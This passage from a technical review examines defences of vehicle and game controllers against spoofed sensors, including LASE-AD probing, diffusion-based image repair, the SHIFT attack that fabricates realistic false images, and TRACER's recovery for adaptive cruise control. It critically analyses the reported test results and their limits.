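It's unclear how much of this benefit came from the movement. LASE-AD compares a reading with its two predictions only after a probe, so the version that never probed also lacked this comparison. In the standard cart-pole equations, the effect of a push hardly varies with the pole's angle near upright. With the benchmark's usual masses and pole length, and two angle estimates 0.15 radians apart, the strongest push makes the predicted rates of turn differ by only 0.001 radians per second after one step. Gravity alone makes them differ by about 0.012. Testing a version that made the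 comparison while keeping its normal command would show whether the push was needed.

### From a pendulum to a vehicle

The total failure of the alternatives is weak evidence of how they would perform on vehicles, because a balanced pole magnifies errors very quickly. With the usual dimensions, an error of 0.1 degrees in the predicted angle grows to almost 3 degrees in one second, and after two seconds the prediction is useless. The acceleration error used in earlier examples puts a drone's predicted position off by only 10 centimetres after two seconds. The pole is a better model for a drone with a spoofed gyroscope, because such a drone can overturn within seconds.

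The cart also had overlapping sensors, so the remaining sensors could still locate it after LASE-AD removed one. Many drones have no substitute for GPS. Every attack was a constant error large enough to topple the pole, so the results don't show whether LASE-AD would detect the slow drift that DeLorean's published rule misses.

Probing would be riskier on a road than on a track. A car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has 85 centimetres to spare on each side. Turning its front wheels 2 degrees for a second at 10 metres per second would move it 65 centimetres sideways, on top of any error the spoofing had already caused. Other drivers might also react to the swerve, and the published constraints cover only the vehicle's own state.

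Those constraints apply only to the next time step, which was 5 milliseconds in the test. A car at 10 metres per second that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 12.5 metres to stop, so a command can pass the check when a collision is already unavoidable. To prevent this, an engineer would have to limit the safe set to states from which the car can still stop. The constraints also cover only two estimates, whereas the safety filters for redundant sensors cover every plausible state. An attacker might also exploit the probes by keeping a sensor's probability just above one half, so that the vehicle keeps making forceful movements.

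### Interrupting a learned controller

Most of LASE-AD doesn't depend on the controller. Its detector compares sensor readings with the EKF's prediction, so it doesn't need a second network that imitates the controller, as PID-Piper's would. But a probe replaces the controller's command. A linear-quadratic regulator responds to the resulting state, but a neural network may be given a state that its own commands would never have produced. If the network has a memory or takes its previous command as an input, that information also won't match what the vehicle did.

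Experiments with safety filters, which also override a network's commands, give some idea of the effect. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) used reinforcement learning to train networks to fly a small simulated drone along a figure of eight. A network trained without a filter scored 222.1 out of 250 on its own and 200.2 when they added one. A network trained with the filter scored 214.1. On a real drone, with the filter on, the first network scored 263.5 out of 375 and the second 316.1. However, a network trained without the filter but penalised for breaking the limits reached 311.7. Much of the gain therefore came from learning to stay within the limits.

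*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a network can learn to perform as well as the best safe controller if the same ideal filter overrides it in training and in use. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also calls it critical to use the same filter in both, because the network learns to avoid unnecessary overrides. The proof doesn't cover LASE-AD as it stands, because the filter's correction depends only on the current state and the proposed command, while a LASE-AD probe also depends on the probability that a sensor is spoofed, which the network doesn't receive.

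An engineer could train the network with probes and spoofed sensors, and give it that probability as an extra input. The network would also need plenty of practice without interruptions. In the simulated drone tests, the network that scored 214.1 with its filter scored only 31.2 without it. Nobody has tested LASE-AD with a learned controller. The version that never probes would be easier to try, since it leaves the network in control and changes only the state estimate the network receives.

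## Learned models that repair camera images and car-following data

Most of the methods described so far predict a few quantities, such as position and velocity, from equations of motion. A network that steers from camera images needs a different defence, because those equations cannot predict what will come into view around the next bend. The defence uses a second model, trained on unspoofed images, to turn a suspicious image into a plausible one. This works well against attacks that make images look unnatural, but much less well when a false image looks genuine.

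### Removing noise in small steps

Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning Against Adversarial State Perturbations*, repaired images with a diffusion model. Researchers train such a model by adding random noise to clean images a little at a time. If $z_0$ is a clean image, the noisier versions are

$$z_i = \sqrt{1-\beta_i}\; z_{i-1} + \sqrt{\beta_i}\; \eta_i$$

where $\eta_i$ is random noise and the small number $\beta_i$ sets how much of it each step adds. After enough steps, only noise remains. A neural network learns to estimate the noise in an image, written $\epsilon_\theta(z_i, i)$, and the model uses this estimate to go back one step:

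$$z_{i-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_i}}\left( z_i - \frac{\beta_i}{\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_i}}\; \epsilon_\theta(z_i, i) \right) + \text{a little fresh noise}$$

Here $\bar{\alpha}_i$ is the product of the factors $1-\beta$ for all steps up to $i$. An image generator starts from pure noise and runs every step backwards. Sun and Zheng start from the image the controller received and run only a few steps, 10 or 30 in one version. Most attacks on image controllers add a faint pattern across the whole picture, and the model removes that pattern along with other noise.

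The video game Pong shows why a diffusion model can repair attacked images. One white bar on the screen always has a brightness of 236 on a scale of 0 to 255. An attack that changes each pixel by up to 15 levels spreads the bar's pixels between 221 and 251, a variation that never occurs in the real game. The model has learned what the bar looks like, so it moves the pixels back towards 236.

### Choosing an action from several repaired images

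The fresh noise makes each repair slightly different. Sun and Zheng repair the same image four times, which gives a set $M$ of possible true images. A deep Q-network (DQN) then estimates $Q(m,a)$, the total future reward from action $a$ if $m$ is the true image. The controller chooses the action with the best worst case:

$$a = \arg\max_a \; \min_{m \in M} \; Q(m,a)$$

Suppose three repaired images show an empty crossing and the fourth shows a pedestrian. Continuing scores 10 if the crossing is empty and −50 if it isn't, while braking scores 6 if it is empty and 5 if it isn't. The car chooses the action with the better worst case, which is −50 for continuing and 5 for braking, so it brakes even though continuing scores higher for three of the four images.

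This resembles the safety filters for redundant sensors. Those filters' list of plausible states always contains the true state if the attacker spoofs no more sensors than assumed, but four samples from a diffusion model are not guaranteed to include it.

Sun and Zheng prove a limit on the reward lost to this caution, for a simplified method without image repair. The limit is proportional to $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the weight of each future reward relative to the one before it. This factor is 19,900 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. The limit also grows with the number of possible states, which makes it useless for images.

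### Tests in two video games and a maze

In the tests, the attacker knew the policy, saw every true image and could alter all of them. An undefended network lost Pong by the maximum margin, −21, under two of the three kinds of attack, even when each pixel changed by only one brightness level. Two earlier defences, SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN, train the network to react less sharply to small changes. They scored a perfect 21 when pixels changed by one level but −20 or worse at 15 levels. At 15 levels, Sun and Zheng's method scored between 19.3 and 19.7 in Pong and about 29 in Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road. An undefended network scored 34 in Freeway without an attack and zero with one.

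In Pong, nearly all of this came from repairing the images. Under the strongest attack, an ordinary network given one repaired image scored 18.8, compared with 19.3 for the full method. With only ten games, that difference could be due to chance. Choosing actions for the worst case without repairing the images scored −21.

Repairing images takes time. On a desktop graphics card, the method processed 6.6 images per second, so a car travelling at 10 metres per second would move 1.5 metres between decisions. A faster diffusion model processed 93 images per second, which cut that distance to 11 centimetres. It also scored well, though less consistently in Pong. SA-DQN processed 502 images per second.

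None of these tests involved driving, since the player in Freeway only crosses the road. The third environment, a small maze, is more like GPS spoofing because the controller received two coordinates instead of an image. The attacker could shift them by up to 0.5 units, the distance the player moves in one step. A false position in a maze is usually still a possible position, so the defence has nothing unnatural to remove.

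Sun and Zheng therefore used the history of the player's movements. Their method aims to keep every position that is close enough to the reported one and reachable from the positions that were possible one step earlier. A recurrent network approximates this set with 30 candidates. The player earns 200 points for reaching the goal and loses one point per step. Under one of the strongest attacks, the method scored 176, while an undefended network scored −53. Sun and Zheng expected a diffusion model to do worse in the maze because the false positions look so much like true ones.

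### False images that look genuine

The same problem can occur with images. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) present SHIFT, an attack that uses a diffusion model to produce false images instead of removing them. These images look like ordinary ones from the same environment but show a different situation, chosen to make the controller act badly.

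A repair model approximately replaces an image $z$ with the nearest one that could really occur:

$$\text{repair}(z) \approx \arg\min_{z' \in S^*} \lVert z' - z \rVert$$

where $S^*$ is the set of genuine images. If an attacker adds faint noise to a picture of a pedestrian on a crossing, the nearest genuine image still contains the pedestrian. If the attacker supplies a realistic picture of the same crossing without the pedestrian, that picture is already in $S^*$ or very close to it, and the repair leaves it almost unchanged. All four repaired images would then show an empty crossing. The worst-case rule would choose to continue, because none of the images it considers contains a pedestrian.

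A limit on the total change to an image doesn't prevent this. The images in these tests were 84 by 84 pixels. With a 90-degree view, a pedestrian 10 metres away covers only about 14 of the 7,056 pixels. If each of those pixels changes by half the brightness range, the distance between the original and altered images is $0.5\sqrt{14} \approx 1.9$. Changing every pixel by 15 levels gives a distance of $84 \times 15/255 \approx 4.9$. Removing the pedestrian is therefore the smaller change, even though it matters far more to the driver.

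SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O alters part of the current scene, for example by removing pedestrians. SHIFT-I shows the controller an imaginary drive, in which the car may already have passed the crossing.

Each version has a weakness. If a pedestrian vanishes between two images, the later image contradicts the earlier one. An imaginary drive is internally consistent, but a single genuine image would expose it. Sun and colleagues found no attack that changed the meaning of the scene, agreed with the preceding images and stayed close to reality.

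These weaknesses suggest that a second sensor would help, much as lane markings can expose a false GPS position. Wheel sensors could show that the car hasn't travelled far enough to have passed the crossing. Detecting a pedestrian whom SHIFT-O has removed would require a sensor that detects people, such as LiDAR. Sun and colleagues didn't test either combination.

### How far driving scores fell

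Sun and colleagues tested SHIFT against SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and a newer method of the same kind, CAR-DQN. They also tested it against two diffusion-based defences, DP-DQN and DMBP. DP-DQN is Sun and Zheng's image method, and DMBP is a repair model that also uses the preceding images.

One test environment was a city in the AirSim simulator, where the controller received a greyscale image from the car's front camera. Without an attack, an undefended network earned an average reward of 40.3 per drive. The table gives the rewards under attack, averaged over ten drives. "A quarter" means the attacker intervened in at most a quarter of the time steps, choosing the steps where the action mattered most.

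| Defence | SHIFT-O, every step | SHIFT-O, a quarter | SHIFT-I, every step | SHIFT-I, a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 | 20.8 | 6.2 | 10.0 |
| SA-DQN | 5.4 | 6.7 | 3.7 | 8.6 |
| WocaR-DQN | 5.2 | 20.7 | 5.1 | 7.5 |
| CAR-DQN | 0.9 | 20.7 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| DP-DQN | 18.8 | 17.8 | 4.8 | 10.5 |
| DMBP | 20.8 | 22.8 | 6.2 | 9.4 |

When SHIFT-O altered every image, the two diffusion-based defences roughly doubled the undefended score, but only to about half the normal reward. They made practically no difference against SHIFT-I. SHIFT-I scores were low even in the "quarter" column, partly because this version keeps supplying imaginary images between its interventions.

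Sun and colleagues claim that SHIFT lowers rewards by more than 50%, but the reduction was smaller in some tests. With DMBP, the car kept 57% of the normal reward when SHIFT-O intervened in a quarter of the steps, and in Freeway the player kept 91%. The AirSim results varied a lot between drives, with standard deviations of up to 17.5.

In Freeway, DP-DQN scored 21.8 when SHIFT-O altered every image. Sun and Zheng had found that a player who always moves forwards scores about 21, so the repaired images helped very little. Under SHIFT-I, DP-DQN scored 10.6, about half what it would have scored by ignoring the images and always moving forwards.

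A separate highway-driving test compared SHIFT with an ordinary noise attack. Its controller was a neural network that gave continuous commands.

| Attack | No defence | DMBP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3 | 22.5 |
| Noise | 2.7 | 16.8 |
| SHIFT-O, every step | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| SHIFT-I, every step | 0.8 | 2.5 |

DMBP restored most of the reward lost to noise but very little of the reward lost to SHIFT. Without an attack, DMBP lowered the reward by less than one point, so the low rewards under SHIFT can't be due to DMBP disturbing normal driving. These rewards don't show how many of the cars crashed.

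SHIFT's false images were also hard to detect. A detector for diffusion-generated images identified more than 95% of the ordinary generated images from the two games, but fewer than 5% of SHIFT's. Sun and colleagues had trained it only on clean images and ordinary generated ones, so training it on SHIFT's images might improve detection.

### Changing pixels and changing the scene

Both groups altered the images digitally, between the camera and the network. To do this in a real car, an attacker would need access to the camera's data connection or the car's computer. That goes beyond sensor spoofing, and an attacker with such access might be able to change the steering command directly. SHIFT took about 0.2 seconds to produce each image. In that time, a camera recording 30 images per second would capture six.

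An attacker with a sticker or projector can't rewrite the whole image, and the false pattern has to work from different distances and angles. However, the pattern can change pixels by much more than 15 brightness levels. The printed pattern that disturbed OpenPilot was a visible object on the vehicle ahead. A repair model might remove a strange pattern, but it would probably leave a realistic false lane line painted on the road, because the image would accurately show what is there. High scores against digital noise therefore don't show that a repair model protects a car from physical attacks.

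### TRACER's trigger for adaptive cruise control

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a suitable distance from the one ahead, needs far less information than a camera-based controller. Its state consists of the gap $s$, the car's speed $v$ and the relative speed $\Delta v$, which is the leader's speed minus the car's own. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, recover this state with neural networks after an attack, but use an equation to decide when to start. The equation, the intelligent driver model, gives the acceleration as

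$$a = \zeta\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta} - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT - \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{\zeta b}}$$

Here $\zeta$ is the maximum acceleration, $v_0$ the desired speed and $s^*$ the desired gap, which depends on a minimum gap $s_0$, a time gap $T$ and a comfortable braking rate $b$. The exponent $\delta$ controls how acceleration falls as the car nears its desired speed. Yang and colleagues fitted these values to recordings of production cars with adaptive cruise control.

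The trigger calculates how strongly the acceleration would respond to a small change in each of the three quantities. For the gap, the sensitivity is

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial s} = \frac{2\zeta\,(s^*)^2}{s^3}$$

With the fitted values, a car following its leader at 24.8 metres per second keeps a gap of 33.8 metres, and the sensitivity is 0.070. If an attacker makes the gap appear 10 metres longer, the sensitivity falls to 0.032. TRACER starts recovery when any of the three sensitivities leaves the range recorded in simulated driving without attacks.

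All three sensitivities depend only on the current reported state, so the trigger checks whether the situation is usual, but not whether the readings are consistent over time. A slow attack could exploit this. Suppose the attacker adds 5 centimetres to the reported gap every second. The cruise control compensates by moving closer to the car ahead, so the reported gap settles only about a quarter of a metre above normal, and its sensitivity changes by less than 1%. After five minutes, the real gap is 15 metres shorter, but the trigger may not have activated.

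### How TRACER recovers the gap

After the trigger, an LSTM network estimates the true state from the last eight reported states, which cover 0.8 seconds. Yang and colleagues added random noise to data from simulated attack-free driving and trained the network to recover the original values.

A second network, the recovery policy, uses this estimate to choose the car's next speed. It learned to imitate the normal cruise control by making its speeds harder to distinguish from the cruise control's for another network trained to tell them apart. Yang and colleagues trained one version of the policy on clean states and another on noisy ones. They then adjusted the noise-trained version until the network used to train the clean version also classified its speeds as normal.

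Finally, TRACER updates the recovered gap $s^r$ from the recovered speed $v^r$:

$$s^r(t+1) = s^r(t) + \Delta t\,\big[v_{\text{leader}}(t+1) - v^r(t+1)\big]$$

This is a roll-forward for the gap, and it requires the leader's true speed. The simulation can supply that speed, but a real car would need another way to measure it, because in several of the tested attacks the car receives false information about its leader.

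### Six attacks on a simulated ring road

In the recovery tests, six cars drove around a simulated 300-metre ring road. One of them used adaptive cruise control and came under attack for 30 seconds. Yang and colleagues compared TRACER's recovery networks with six alternatives: an LSTM, a Transformer, a diffusion model and three imitation-learning methods. The table gives the average gap error in metres over five runs.

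| Attack | TRACER | Best alternative | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed reading frozen | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Readings for another car's leader | 0.28 | 0.35 | 1.11 |
| The same, with a delay | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Nearer cars hidden | 0.21 | 0.77 | 3.20 |
| Noise in gap and relative speed | 0.41 | 0.41 | 1.30 |
| Noise in acceleration command | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.78 |

TRACER had the lowest gap error in every case, and the next best was always an imitation-learning method. Its lead was clearly larger than the variation between runs only when the attack hid the nearer cars. The last attack changed the controller's command rather than a sensor reading, so a better state estimate alone wouldn't have stopped it.

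The traffic was also very steady. Without an attack, the gap averaged about 33.7 metres and never fell below 33.4. A program that always reported the usual gap might have scored nearly as well as TRACER, but Yang and colleagues didn't include one.

They argue that an accurate speed isn't enough to restore the gap. When the attack froze the speed reading, for example, the Transformer's average speed error was only 0.06 metres per second, but its gap error was 10 metres. But a speed error of that size can change the gap by at most 1.8 metres in 30 seconds, so most of the gap error must have another cause, perhaps a wrong starting value.

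The trigger activated in all 60 test attacks. It took less than 0.1 seconds for five of the six attack types, but an average of 8.7 seconds when the speed reading was frozen, because in steady traffic the frozen value stayed close to the true one for a while. Yang and colleagues report no false-alarm rate. The trigger can't raise a false alarm on the driving data that set its ranges, but that doesn't show how it would behave in other traffic.

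The attacked cruise control used the formula above, and only the recovery policy was a learned controller. TRACER could also back up a neural network, since the trigger can calculate its sensitivities from the formula whatever controls the car. However, an engineer would have to train the recovery policy to imitate that network instead.

### When the unusual situation is real

The repair models in these papers learned mainly from clean data. Sun and Zheng trained theirs on 30 games without attacks. DMBP needed extra training on rotated images before it could correct Pong images rotated by 3 degrees. TRACER's networks learned from simulated traffic with added noise, not from the six attacks. Engineers therefore need clean data that covers the situations the vehicle will meet, but not a recording of every possible attack.

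A model that repairs camera images can remove a real object if such objects are rare in its training data. Suppose a mattress lies on the road, and only one training image in 10,000 contains anything similar. Even if the camera image is 100 times as likely with a mattress on the road as without one, the probability that the mattress is real is only about 1%. A model that reproduces the training data faithfully would therefore usually repair the image into an empty road. The chance that at least one of four independent repairs keeps the mattress is about 4%, so planning for the worst case among them rarely helps.

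Running fewer repair steps would preserve more of the original image, but also more of the attacker's noise. Sun and Zheng found that extra steps didn't lower the score in the game Freeway, where the same kinds of object keep appearing. That result may not apply to a road with unfamiliar obstacles. An engineer could add the unrepaired image to the set of possible images, so that an obstacle such as a mattress remains in at least one. But the attacker's noise would then reach the network and could make it misjudge its actions.

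TRACER could make a similar mistake when the car ahead brakes hard. If the leader slows at 4 metres per second squared, after 1.25 seconds it is 5 metres per second slower and the gap has shrunk to about 31 metres. If the following car hasn't reacted yet, the sensitivity to the gap is now 0.23, more than three times its usual value. In steady traffic like that in the tests, this would be far outside the normal range, so the trigger would treat real emergency braking as an attack.

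The recovery networks might still respond correctly, because the last eight readings show the leader slowing down. If they instead restored the usual speed of 24.8 metres per second, the car would hit its leader about four seconds after the braking began. An emergency stop without an attack would test this directly, but Yang and colleagues report none. Neither paper on image repair includes a test with a rare but real obstacle.
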